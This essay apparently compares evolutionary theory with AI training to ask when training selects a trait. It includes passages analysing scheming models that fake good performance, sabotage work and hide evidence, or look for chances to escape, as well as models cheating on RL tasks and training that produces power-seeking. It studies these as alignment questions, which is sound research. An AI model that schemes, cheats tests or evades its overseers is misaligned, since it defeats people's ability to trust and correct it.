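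Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, found that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations. By then the average population grew about 1.7 times as fast as the ancestor in these competitions. They compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with a power law, which slows down but has no maximum. The power law fitted better, and when they fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations only, it also gave the better prediction of what came next. Its approximate form is

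fitness = (1 + 0.005 × generations)^0.095

On this curve, going from 50,000 to 100,000 generations raises fitness by only about 7%. A gain that small would be easy to mistake for a plateau in a shorter or less precise experiment. The environment also stayed the same throughout, so these populations were not adapting to changing conditions.

The growth medium in Lenski's experiment had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to use it, and that population grew several times as large. At generation 30,000, an optimality-based prediction that the bacteria would eat the citrate would have been wrong for all 12 populations.

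Wild populations have had much longer to adapt, but their environments change. *The Strength of Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 62 species. A common measure is the selection gradient, the change in relative fitness associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a trait, holding other measured traits constant. It is zero at an optimum. The median absolute gradient was 0.16, so an individual one standard deviation from the average would typically have fitness about 16% above or below average. The typical gradient is probably smaller than 0.16, because most of the studies had fewer than 135 individuals and random error produces nonzero estimates even when the true gradient is zero.

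Estes and Arnold (2007), in *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis*, compared models of how traits change over periods from a few generations to ten million. In the model that fitted best, the optimum moves within fixed limits and the population follows it. They estimated that most populations lie within about two standard deviations of their optimum. That is close by evolutionary standards, but two standard deviations in the height of adult men is about 14 centimeters.

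The connection between a gradient and a distance is simple if fitness follows a bell-shaped curve around the optimum. Let β be the selection gradient and γ the curvature of selection, which is negative when individuals in the middle do best. The distance to the optimum, in standard deviations, is then

distance = β / (β² − γ).

With β = 0.16 and γ = −0.1, the population is about 1.3 standard deviations from its optimum, and its mean fitness is about 10% below the maximum. Kingsolver and colleagues found positive curvature about as often as negative, so this example is not typical. Still, a prediction that selection keeps traits in a favorable range would succeed for a population like this, while a prediction of the exact value would fail.

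### Low regret and missing traits

Like the model that never checked its answers, a system can score close to the best possible and still lack a trait altogether. If a trait matters in a fraction f of training cases, and lacking it costs c each time, then a system without it has an extra regret of only

f × c.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1% when it should give 99%, on one token out of a million. The mistake adds about 4.6 nats to the loss on that token, but only 0.0000046 nats to the average loss per token. Chinchilla's gap of 0.16 nats could contain more than 30,000 separate mistakes of this kind.

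One of the languages in Well and colleagues' experiments consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb", so the correct rule is to count. After training on 1,000 strings, the network had a perfect score on the test that McCoy and Griffiths had used, which covered only the 25 most frequent strings. But it correctly predicted the end of the string only up to 38 a's. Under the rule that generated the language, only about one string in five million is longer than that, so failing on all of them hardly affects the average loss. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45 a's.

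*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can have lower perplexity, and therefore lower loss, even though it is wrong more often. Suppose one model assigns 60% probability to the right answer on every yes-or-no question. It is always right, and its loss is 0.51. Another model assigns the right answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time, but its loss is 0.24.

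The same arithmetic applies to RL. Suppose one task in 1,000 is impossible to solve honestly, and cheating would pass it 90% of the time. A model that never cheats then lowers its average pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, so we can't tell from a regret bound of one percentage point whether a model cheats. By contrast, a model whose loss is 0.16 nats above the floor cannot lack a skill that would lower its loss by two nats on every tenth token, because lacking that skill would alone put it 0.2 nats above the floor.

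## When an advantage is too small to be selected

A system can also lack a favored trait because chance outweighs the trait's advantage, which is the subject of premise 2. Population geneticists have worked out how large an advantage must be for selection to affect a trait's spread more than random drift does. Part of their theory applies to AI training.

### The chance that a mutation spreads

Most new mutations soon disappear, even useful ones, because their few carriers happen to die or to pass on the other copy of the gene. A mutation that spreads to the whole population has reached fixation. Kimura (1962), in *On the probability of fixation of mutant genes in a population*, calculated how likely this is. He treated the frequency x of a gene variant as a quantity that changes slightly each generation, by sx(1 − x) on average and with a variance of x(1 − x)/(2N). Here s is the variant's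 selective advantage and N is the number of breeding individuals, each with two copies of the gene. Selection produces the average change, and drift produces the variance. If the variant starts at frequency p, its chance of fixation is

(1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

A new mutation is one copy among 2N, so p = 1/(2N) and the formula becomes

chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

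As s approaches zero, this probability approaches 1/(2N), the chance for a neutral mutation. In a very large population it is about 2s, the rule of thumb that Gould and Lewontin cited. The table shows what happens to a mutation with an advantage of one in a million.

| Breeding individuals (N) | Chance of fixation | Chance for a neutral mutation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.02 |
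| 1 million | 1 in 491,000 | 1 in 2 million | 4.1 |
| 100 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 200 million | 400 |

In the smallest population, the useful mutation is only 2% more likely to spread to every member than a neutral one. In the largest it is 400 times as likely, although any single copy will still almost certainly disappear. The ratio depends only on the product of the population size N and the mutation's advantage s. When 4Ns is far below 1, drift decides the outcome, and when it is far above 1, selection has a strong influence.

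Kimura also considered an advantage that fluctuates randomly between generations. If its variance is ten times its average, a variant that starts at a frequency of 1% has only about a 3% chance of taking over, even in a population so large that ordinary drift hardly matters. An advantage therefore has to be fairly consistent as well as large enough.

### The drift barrier

Tomoko Ohta's nearly neutral theory, developed in the 1970s, concerns slightly harmful mutations. Selection reliably removes them only if their disadvantage is greater than about one divided by the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of genetic drift. A mutation with a disadvantage of one in a million is only 2% less likely than a neutral one to spread to every member of a population of 10,000, but it practically never does so in a population of 100 million.

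Small populations should therefore end up with slight defects that large ones avoid. In *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, Lynch models traits under constant selection and finds that their averages deviate from the optimum by an amount that depends on effective population size. Lynch's best-known example is the mutation rate. No species has reduced its rate to zero, even though most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. According to the drift-barrier hypothesis, selection lowers the rate until the advantage of lowering it further is too small to overcome drift.

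Suppose that asexual bacteria have U harmful mutations per genome per generation. A variant that cuts this rate by a tenth has an advantage of about U/10. If the effective population size is one million, drift outweighs advantages below about one in a million, so U stops falling at about 0.00001. With an effective population of 10,000, it stops at about 0.001, which is 100 times higher. In sexual species, U stops falling at an even higher level. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that a gene variant that causes extra mutations soon becomes separated from most of them as chromosomes mix. Selection against the variant therefore reflects only about one generation's worth of damage.

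Comparisons between species broadly fit the hypothesis. *The divergence of mutation rates and spectra across the Tree of Life* reports that mutation rates range over three orders of magnitude and that, within every major group of organisms, species with larger effective populations have lower rates. The pattern is less clear among animals. In their review *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) found roughly one to ten mutations per billion base pairs per generation in all the animals they compared, though generation times varied a thousandfold. One possible reason is that two effects roughly cancel. Long-lived species tend to have small populations, and so more drift, but a gene variant that adds mutations every year also does more damage before a long-lived animal reproduces.

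Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, doubt that drift is what stops the improvement. They let 96 lines of yeast accumulate mutations with almost no selection, by repeatedly regrowing each line from a single cell, and analyzed the resulting mutation rates in 44 of them. If selection had already pushed yeast's rate as low as drift allows, random damage should nearly always raise it. The rate rose significantly in 19 lines but fell significantly in 13, and in ten of those it fell by at least half. Deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, also nearly halved the rate. For nine species, Liu and Zhang compared the observed number of mutations per functional genome per generation with their own estimate of the drift barrier. Five of the nine are shown here:

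| Species | Effective population size | Estimated barrier | Observed rate | Observed ÷ barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 | about 2,100 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 0.0015 | 0.19 | about 130 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.70 | about 47 |
| Human | 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.9 | about 19 |

They conclude that selection holds yeast's mutation rate at an intermediate level. This might be because copying DNA accurately takes time and energy, or because some mutations are useful.

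The estimated barriers depend on several uncertain quantities, and the link between mutation rates and population size still needs an explanation, so this doesn't refute the drift-barrier hypothesis. But it shows that a trait can miss its supposed optimum for reasons other than noise. The biologist may have overlooked a disadvantage that puts the real optimum somewhere else. Similarly, if a coding model never checks its answers, the advantage of checking may be too small for training to select, or checking may lose reward by making answers longer, which the forecaster overlooked.

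### Where evolution settles in the long run

Over a very long time, a population fixes many mutations, some good and some bad. Suppose that either everyone has genotype A or everyone has genotype B, that mutations between the two are rare and equally common in both directions, and that B has an advantage of s. In the long run, the population must switch from A to B as often as it switches back. The ratio of time spent with B to time spent with A therefore equals the probability that a mutation from A to B fixes, divided by the probability that a mutation from B to A fixes. Kimura's formula makes this ratio e^((4N − 2)s), or about e^(4Ns). If s is one in a million, a population of 10,000 has B about 51% of the time, a population of one million about 98% of the time, and a population of 100 million practically always.

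Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that for any number of genotypes, the long-run probability of a genotype is proportional to its fitness raised to a power that grows with population size. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* (2026) gives the power as twice the effective population size when mutations are rare. The probabilities of a physical system's states have the same mathematical form, with low energy in place of high fitness and low temperature in place of a large population.

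The number of alternatives also matters. Suppose 1,000 genotypes are each one part in a million less fit than the best genotype. In a population of one million, the best genotype is 55 times as likely as any one of the others, but the population has it only about 5% of the time. In a population of ten million, it has the best genotype nearly all the time. Sella and Hirsh describe this balance between selection and drift with a quantity they call free fitness.

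Mutation can also produce some genotypes more often than others. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* accounts for this by multiplying the effect of selection by a factor that depends on the mutation process. *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (2022) analyzes a different model, in which the long-run distribution is exactly the product of a "breeding" factor and a selection factor. The breeding factor is analogous to a prior probability, and the selection factor to the strength of the evidence. Mallen's proposal for AI motivations has the same structure, combining a prior with fitness.

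### Noise in gradient descent

Gradient descent is noisy too, and the variance of each step's gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size, the number of examples averaged in that step. Near a minimum of the loss, the true slope is almost zero, so the noise keeps the parameters from settling. Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei showed in 2017 that SGD with a constant step size can approximately sample from a Bayesian posterior. In 2018, Samuel Smith and Quoc Le related the amount of noise to the ratio of step size to batch size.

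In the simplest case, the noise is the same everywhere and in every direction. A long run with small steps then visits each parameter setting with a probability proportional to

e^(−loss/T), where T = step size × noise variance / (2 × batch size).

The noise variance is the variance of the gradient from a single example. T is a temperature, and 1/T corresponds to population size in Sella and Hirsh's analysis. For example, with a step size of 0.001, a noise variance of 1 and a batch of 50, T is 0.00001. A setting whose loss is lower by 0.00001 is then about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, but one whose loss is lower by 0.000001 is only 1.1 times as likely. Quadrupling the batch size raises these ratios to about 55 and 1.5.

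The parallel with evolution has limits. Mutations arise whether or not they help, whereas the gradient gives a downhill direction for every parameter at once. Even a very gentle slope therefore pushes the model in a consistent direction. Over n steps, the effect of a constant push grows in proportion to n, while the effect of independent noise grows only in proportion to √n. Batch size also corresponds only roughly to population size, because training changes a single model. Biologists have not settled the comparison between population size and temperature either. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* argues that population size can stand in for inverse temperature only if the environment stays fixed, and it keeps the two separate.

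The formula for gradient descent also describes a run long enough to visit every region of the parameter space, but real runs end much sooner. Developers usually reduce the step size toward the end, which lowers the noise while the model is still changing. A wide region of slightly worse settings (a flat basin, if the loss hardly changes within it) can also be more likely overall than a narrow region of better ones, as with the 1,000 inferior genotypes.

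### How many attempts reveal an advantage

In RL, noise can hide a small slope more easily, because the gradient itself comes from the rewards of sampled attempts. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each with 64 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 102,400 attempts in all. Half of the attempts show some trait, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference in average reward between attempts with and without the trait is then

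2 × 0.5 / √102,400 ≈ 0.003.

If the trait's true advantage is 0.001, noise will make it look harmful in about 37% of such runs. If the advantage is 0.01, this happens in fewer than one run in 1,000. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of attempts, detecting an advantage a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many attempts. The main RL run in *DeepSeek-R1* had about 5.3 million attempts, which would lower the standard error to about 0.0004. In a run of that length, a trait with an advantage of 0.001 would look beneficial about 99% of the time.

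Noise is a bigger problem for rare traits. If only 1% of the 102,400 attempts show the trait, the standard error is about 0.016, and noise could easily hide even an advantage of 0.01. Comparing attempts at the same question reduces the noise by removing differences in difficulty between questions. If the standard deviation within a group is only 0.2, the standard error for a trait that half the attempts show falls from about 0.003 to 0.00125.

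### Simplicity and speed in the argument about scheming

Many of the advantages cited in the dispute over scheming are much smaller than these. One is the simplicity of a schemer's goal, which Hubinger expects to outweigh the disadvantage of its extra reasoning.

Carlsmith tried to estimate how much this could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, so a schemer that didn't need honesty in its goal would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer has to understand honesty anyway to predict what its developers will reward, so it would save only the parameters needed to turn an existing concept into a goal, perhaps by pointing to it. If the model has about 10¹⁵ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one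 parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

A schemer also has to do extra reasoning to work out that performing well in training serves its real goal. Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out up to 10,000 computational steps in sequence for each input and uses ten of them for this reasoning. That is about 0.1% of its computation, a share 1,000 times as large as the share of parameters saved on even the more generous estimate. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity, but warns that both could be "in the noise" compared with factors such as how early the developers stop training.

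A rough calculation supports the warning. Suppose that each doubling of a model's computation raises its pass rate by five percentage points. Losing 0.1% of the computation then lowers the average reward by about 0.00007. If half of the attempts came from schemers, it would take about 190 million attempts for the standard error of the difference to fall to that level, 36 times as many as in the main *DeepSeek-R1* run. If losing a millionth of the parameters has the same effect as losing a millionth of the computation, detecting that loss to the same standard would take about 190 trillion attempts.

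Training might still register these differences. Scheming could take up much more than 0.1% of a model's computation. A schemer that wants to escape has to keep checking whether an opportunity is real or a trap, and one that sabotages its work has to hide the evidence. If this took up 5% of its computation, the same assumptions would give a loss of about 0.004 in reward, more than eight standard errors in a run as long as the one in *DeepSeek-R1*. Carlsmith notes that developers could also make scheming a greater disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure or setting better traps. A model that cares about its task for its own sake might also be better at it, as a person who loves stacking bricks may do it better than someone who only wants the money. Carlsmith finds that argument speculative, but an advantage of even one percentage point would be large enough for RL to detect.

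Simplicity might matter even if it doesn't increase reward. Carlsmith discusses work by Chris Mingard and others that treats SGD as approximately Bayesian sampling and finds that randomly chosen parameters are more likely to produce simple functions. If each extra bit in a goal's description halved its prior probability, 50 extra bits would make the goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely. A saving that is a tiny share of the network's capacity could then determine which goal the network learns. But nobody has shown that goals inside a trained network follow this rule, and 50 bits was an upper limit.

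Carlsmith points out that if SGD preferred simplicity this strongly and the simplest long-term goal were to maximize hydrogen, SGD should produce a model with that goal even if all its training was about gold coins. Someone who finds this implausible should also doubt that simplicity gives schemers a large advantage. A model whose goal would keep changing into a simpler one might also have little reason to scheme, because scheming would not protect its current goal. If differences in simplicity and speed are too small to affect what training selects, the probability of scheming depends mostly on the prior.

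### A trait carried by a small part of the reward

A small part of the reward can still change a model if its effect is consistently in the same direction. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small language models, the students, to write lists of invented words or numbers. The reward for each list was the log-probability that a judge model assigned to it. A system prompt or fine-tuning had made the judge prefer a particular animal, such as elephants, but the rules prevented the student from writing that animal's name. Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal, and compared the two students' preferences after 80 steps.

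The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two of which were excluded before training. In 17 of the other 46, the students' preferences differed in the direction of their judges' preferences by more than chance would explain. On average, the difference changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and it rarely changed which animal a student named when asked.

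The judges' preferences affected the scores in ways that had little to do with animals. A judge tended to favor invented words that shared letters with its animal's name, and the judges for some animals preferred larger numbers. The parameter changes that made the student more likely to produce the favored lists also happened to shift its preference between the animals. Liking elephants didn't earn the student any reward, so the new preference was a by-product of training, like the change in brain size in the mice that experimenters selected only for body size.

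Differences between the two judges' scores made up only a few percent of the reward's variance. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi removed these differences by rewarding both students with the average of the two scores. The difference between the students disappeared, although each student changed as much overall as before. Only chance could have separated students with identical rewards, so this mainly confirms that the original difference came from the judges, not a flaw in the comparison.

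By the earlier calculation, a few percent of the variance is a lot. If a feature accounts for a share v of the reward's variance over n attempts, its effect is about √(v × n) standard errors. Each of these runs had 20,480 attempts, so a feature with 1% of the variance has an effect of about 14 standard errors. Only part of this effect acts on the animal preference. The size of that part depends on how strongly the difference between the judges' scores correlates with the changes that move the preference, a covariance like the one in biology's Price equation. A correlation of 0.15, roughly typical of the experiment, would reduce the 14 standard errors to about two.

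So small, consistent differences in reward can matter, but this experiment doesn't show that differences as small as Carlsmith's would. Under the assumptions above, spending 0.1% of the computation on scheming would account for about five billionths of the reward's variance.

The share of the variance also isn't enough to predict what a student will learn. When Kim and Choi used judges built from a different or larger model, the judges' preferences still affected their scores, but the judges favored different lists, and no combination showed a clear transfer. With judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's view of its own manner had clearly shifted by the end of training in six of twelve combinations, but in two of those six it had moved away from what the judge liked.

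## Flat optima and equally good solutions

Even if a training run reaches the best possible score, the resulting model may not have the trait, because a model without it may score just as well. Premise 5 would then be false. This can happen in three ways.

The score may peak so gently that a system far from the best setting scores almost as well. For example, a coding model might earn the most reward with 500-word answers and only slightly less with 300 or 800 words. The best solutions may also form a connected region, so a system can move gradually between them without losing reward. A model that can sort a list in two equally reliable ways scores the same however often it uses each. Or the best solutions may be separate, with worse ones in between. A network can add numbers by applying a rule or by looking up memorized sums, and a network halfway between the two might do neither properly.

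### Gentle peaks and sharp ones

Near a smooth peak, the score usually falls with the square of the distance from the best setting. A system with a regret of at most r then satisfies

distance from the best setting ≤ √(2r / curvature).

If one peak has a hundredth of the curvature of another, a trait can be ten times as far from the optimum for the same regret. When a peak is flat, we can use optimality to predict a range for the trait but not a single value.

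Selection can itself bring a population to a flat part of the fitness curve. An enzyme speeds up one step in a chain of chemical reactions. When the enzyme is scarce, more of it raises the output of the whole chain, but when it is plentiful, other steps limit the output. Hartl, Dykhuizen and Dean (1985) argued that selection should therefore raise an enzyme's activity until further improvements increase fitness by only about 1/(4Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size. After that, many small changes in activity are nearly neutral, and whether they spread or disappear depends largely on genetic drift.

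Suppose fitness is proportional to a/(a + 1), where a is the enzyme's activity, measured in units of the activity that gives half the maximum output. A mutation that raises activity by 1% has an advantage of about 0.01/(a + 1). Selection for such mutations fades when this advantage falls to 1/(4Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size, and this happens when a is about 0.04 × Nₑ. With an effective population of 10,000, selection fades at an activity of about 400, where fitness is 99.75% of its maximum. With one million, it fades at about 40,000, which is a hundred times the activity but raises fitness by only about a quarter of a percent, to 99.9975% of its maximum.

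The plateau doesn't extend to low activity levels. In the smaller population, a mutation that halved the activity would reduce fitness by about 0.25%, and selection would easily remove it. The theory can therefore predict roughly the minimum activity, but not the exact level. *Protein Homeostasis Imposes a Barrier on Functional Integration of Horizontally Transferred Genes* reports measurements that fit this pattern for DHFR, an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to live. Strains with less DHFR activity than normal grew more slowly, while strains with more did not clearly grow faster.

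Hartl and colleagues listed exceptions, including enzymes with a sharply defined best activity. The proteins that let *E. coli* feed on lactose are one example of a sharper peak, because making them slows the cell's growth. Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, measured this slowdown and the benefit of the proteins when lactose is present. They predicted the best protein level for each lactose concentration by finding where the benefit most exceeded the slowdown. They then let bacteria evolve at several fixed concentrations, and the cells reached the predicted levels within a few hundred generations.

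A substantial advantage would produce about that speed. In the earlier bacteria example, the wait at a 5% advantage would be about 190 generations. The experiment was also unusually favorable to the prediction, since the environment stayed constant and the bacteria only had to adjust how much they made of something they already produced.

### Estimating how optimized a system is

If selection is weaker where mistakes do less harm, a system with many parts should be closest to the optimum in the parts that matter most. Pérez-Escudero and colleagues tested this in *Structure of deviations from optimality in biological systems* (2009). They compared the positions of neurons in the worm *C. elegans* with the layout that needs the least wiring, and the rates of chemical reactions in *E. coli* with those that would produce the most growth. In both cases, the deviations were larger where deviating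 did less harm.

With this result, we can partly predict an optimality model's failures, but only if we choose the right score. *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* found that rearranging the worm's neurons could cut the total length of its wiring by 48%. Long connections let signals pass through fewer neurons, so the worm's actual layout may be closer to optimal under a score that counts processing steps as well as wire length.

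Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, treat the degree of optimality as a quantity to estimate. They assume that the probability of a parameter setting θ is

P(θ) = e^(β × U(θ)) / Z.

U is the utility, the score the biologist thinks matters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Like 1/T in the formula for gradient descent, a larger β concentrates the probability on the best settings. When β is zero, every setting is equally likely. Biologists can estimate β from data to measure how strongly a system's settings are biased toward high utility, instead of testing whether the system is optimal.

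The method was tested on simulated neurons with two parameters, the position and the steepness of the neuron's response to a stimulus. Utility was the amount of information a neuron's firing gave about which of three situations the animal was in, such as the presence of a predator. Four parameter settings tied for the highest utility, and broad ridges of nearly equal utility surrounded them. For a population of 64 neurons with a true β of 12, the method estimated β at 12.8. A β of that size confines the neurons to about 30% of the possible settings.

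In another population, all the neurons had similar settings, but these lay outside the region of high utility, and the estimate of β was zero. Orzack and Sober would call a trait optimal only if individuals were alike. The simulation shows that individuals can also be alike for reasons other than optimality.

The method needs a baseline, and Młynarski and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of possible settings affects the result. Two of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models cheated, so a baseline that treated cheating and not cheating as equally likely would give a negative β, as though training had worked against reward. A sensible baseline would start from the low rate at which the models cheated before RL.

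### Regions of equally good solutions

The growth of the DHFR strains depended on the amount of enzyme in the cell multiplied by the efficiency of each molecule. If we ignore the resources needed to make protein, a cell with half as many molecules, each twice as efficient, would grow just as fast. The best solutions therefore lie along a curve, and we can predict the product but not either factor alone.

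The same is true of eyes, which have many more parameters. A regular grid of light receptors captures the most information, but the receptors in the human retina are arranged irregularly. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) compared a regular grid of 1,141 simulated receptors with the same number scattered at random. The grid was better at every noise level tested, but only slightly. An irregular retina can therefore perform almost optimally, even though it would be wrong to predict that human eyes have a regular grid because that arrangement is best.

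Insect eyes are regular, and for a good reason. Each receptor has its own lens, so moving a receptor also changes the size of a lens. Small lenses blur the image through diffraction, by an angle of about λ/d for light of wavelength λ and a lens of width d. Large lenses leave room for fewer of them, and on a head of radius R each then covers an angle of about d/R. The best compromise is roughly

d = √(λR).

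If the two kinds of blur add, a lens of twice or half the optimal width gives a 25% coarser image. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) reports that the biologist Horace Barlow measured insects in a museum and found that lens width does grow with the square root of head size. Bialek advises checking how well random mechanisms perform before using optimality to predict anything. If they score highly, we learn little about how a system works from the claim that it maximizes its score.

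Neural networks also have regions of equally good solutions, some of which follow from simple algebra. A common type of artificial neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights that lead into such a neuron (including its bias) by any positive number, and dividing the weights that lead out by the same number, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Every best setting of the weights therefore lies on a continuous curve of equally good settings.

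In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found that separately trained image classifiers are connected by curved paths along which the loss stays low and nearly constant. Networks along such a path can disagree about particular images, and Garipov's group improved accuracy by averaging their predictions. Low loss is therefore not enough to predict how a network on the path would classify a disputed image.

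Noise favors the larger of two regions with equal loss, and one can be vastly larger than the other. Suppose two basins have the same lowest loss, but one has half the curvature in each of 100 directions. It is then √2 times as wide in each direction at any given loss, so its volume is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as large. This is why many researchers expect SGD to favor flat basins. But curvature alone is an unreliable measure of flatness because, as Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017, rescaling weights can make the same network look flat or sharp.

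### Simplicity against regret

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses a measure of complexity that rescaling does not affect. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ (unrelated to the wavelength above) is the local learning coefficient. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, each parameter that needs a precise value adds 1/2 to λ, and a parameter that has no effect adds nothing. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that much of the network can vary with little effect on the loss.

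Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to RL. They consider an idealized Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes and gives each region of settings a probability proportional to e^(−F), where approximately

F = n × regret + λ × ln n.

The second term comes from volume. After n episodes, only settings within about 1/n of a region's lowest regret keep much of their probability, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), which equals e^(−λ ln n). The cost of regret grows in proportion to n, but the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy with higher regret can therefore be more probable at first and lose out later. The change comes at the number of episodes n* that satisfies

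n* / ln n* = difference in λ / difference in regret.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative predictions on a simulated mouse in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, reduced by about 2% for every extra step. In the main version, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. Training typically went through three phases separated by rapid changes. The mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, taking a route through the cheese if one existed. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the estimates of λ for these three policies averaged 29.5, 125.5 and 328.3, so complexity rose as regret fell.

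For example, a corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese in a little over 40% of episodes, so its average reward is about 0.37 lower than the best policy's. The difference in λ is 202.8, so n*/ln n* is about 548 and n* is about 4,600 episodes. The table gives F for both policies, and the policy with the lower F is more probable.

| Episodes | Seeking the corner | Seeking the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,237 | 2,268 |
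| 4,600 | 2,760 | 2,769 |
| 10,000 | 4,856 | 3,024 |

If the difference in regret were only 0.01, the change would come at about 252,000 episodes. If there were no difference, the simpler policy would stay ahead forever. Similarly, when the cheese is always in the corner of the grid, both policies earn full reward. The mouse learns to seek the corner, and it keeps doing so even if someone later moves the cheese.

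The formula predicts the order of the phases much better than their timing. Each training step used 9,600 parallel copies of the grid, so the idealized learner in the example would stop corner-seeking almost immediately. But in a later set of 105 runs with the same settings, only 35% had reached the cheese-seeking phase after 5,000 steps. A corner-seeking mouse seldom moves right or down, so it rarely earns the rewards that would reinforce those moves, and this could account for much of the delay. Elliott and colleagues say the relationship between their idealized learner and SGD remains an open problem.

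They suggest that the same trade-off could produce power-seeking. Across many environments, acquiring resources might be simpler than following a separate strategy for each, so a model might learn to do it even though it earns less reward. This would reverse the usual argument, because the power-seeking would come from training that fell short of the optimum. The idea is plausible, but they have not measured how complex the two kinds of policy would be.

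The theory also assumes that an optimal policy almost always gets the best possible return, which is true in this grid but false in most environments where luck affects the return.

### The same policy in different networks

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues looked inside the networks that had solved the grid. They measured how the complexity of each part of a network responds when a particular starting position becomes slightly more common in training, and they call this response a susceptibility. Two networks can follow the same policy and still have different susceptibilities if they handle some positions with simpler machinery than others.

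In one set of runs, the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, so training did not favor treating any direction differently from the others. Yet after 2,000 steps, 80 of the 101 networks treated one or two directions differently. The exception might be a mouse directly to the left of the cheese in one network and directly above it in another. Which directions a network treated differently depended more on its random starting parameters than on the random episodes used in training.

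These differences affected how the networks worked. The researchers pushed each network's internal activity toward what it would be if the cheese were on the opposite side of the mouse, and measured how hard they had to push before the mouse turned the wrong way. When they pushed at the last layer before the output, the special directions required a harder push on average in 76% of the networks they could test. So networks with nearly the same score can respond differently to the same disturbance.

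The training data could also determine which direction became special. Reserving 20% of episodes for a mouse directly to the right of the cheese made that the only special direction in 60 of 100 networks, compared with about 15% under uniform training. Reserving 30% made it the only special direction in 77.

Complexity kept falling after the policy had settled. By the end of training, the test for special directions found them in only 2 of 97 networks, which suggests SGD was gradually replacing a lopsided solution with a more uniform one. But the original special directions were still harder to disturb, and the researchers could not explain why. An inspection that finds no difference may therefore have missed one. These results come from one small environment, and measuring susceptibilities in the RL of a large language model would take much more compute.

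Solutions that score equally well on one task can also differ on other tasks. *Jointly efficient encoding and decoding in neural populations* describes simulated groups of neurons that learn to represent a stimulus. Several optimal solutions modeled the stimulus equally accurately, but they compressed the information to different degrees and generalized differently.

### What decides a tie

When solutions score equally well, the one that training reaches may depend on the random starting parameters, as in the uniform grid, or on simplicity, as when the cheese is always in the corner. Noise can favor a wide basin over a narrow one. In a language model, the starting point also includes everything learned in pretraining, which influences the result much more than a random choice of direction does.

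The claim that training favors X then needs a further argument about which of these influences matters and why it points toward X. If rival motives tie for the top score, as in Mallen's account, longer training alone doesn't supply that argument. One check is to repeat the same RL from several starting models. If they all reach the same score but only some end up with X, the score did not determine whether they would have it.

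Hubinger argues that training favors schemers among equally good solutions because their goals are simple, but λ depends on every part of a network that needs precise values to produce the behavior, including the reasoning that leads a schemer from its goal to good performance in training. A corner-seeking mouse has a low λ because it needs to know little about where the cheese is, whereas a schemer has to know a great deal about its training. A schemer could therefore have a short goal and still have a higher λ than a model that cares about its task directly. Estimating λ for two networks with equal scores and different motives would test Hubinger's argument more directly than counting the bits in their goals.

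## Whether the favored behavior is ever tried

Solutions can only compete, or tie, if training finds them, so the argument also needs premise 3, that X is within reach.

### Why untried behavior has no effect

After a batch of attempts, RL changes the model's parameters by roughly

step size × average of (relative score × gradient of the attempt's log-probability).

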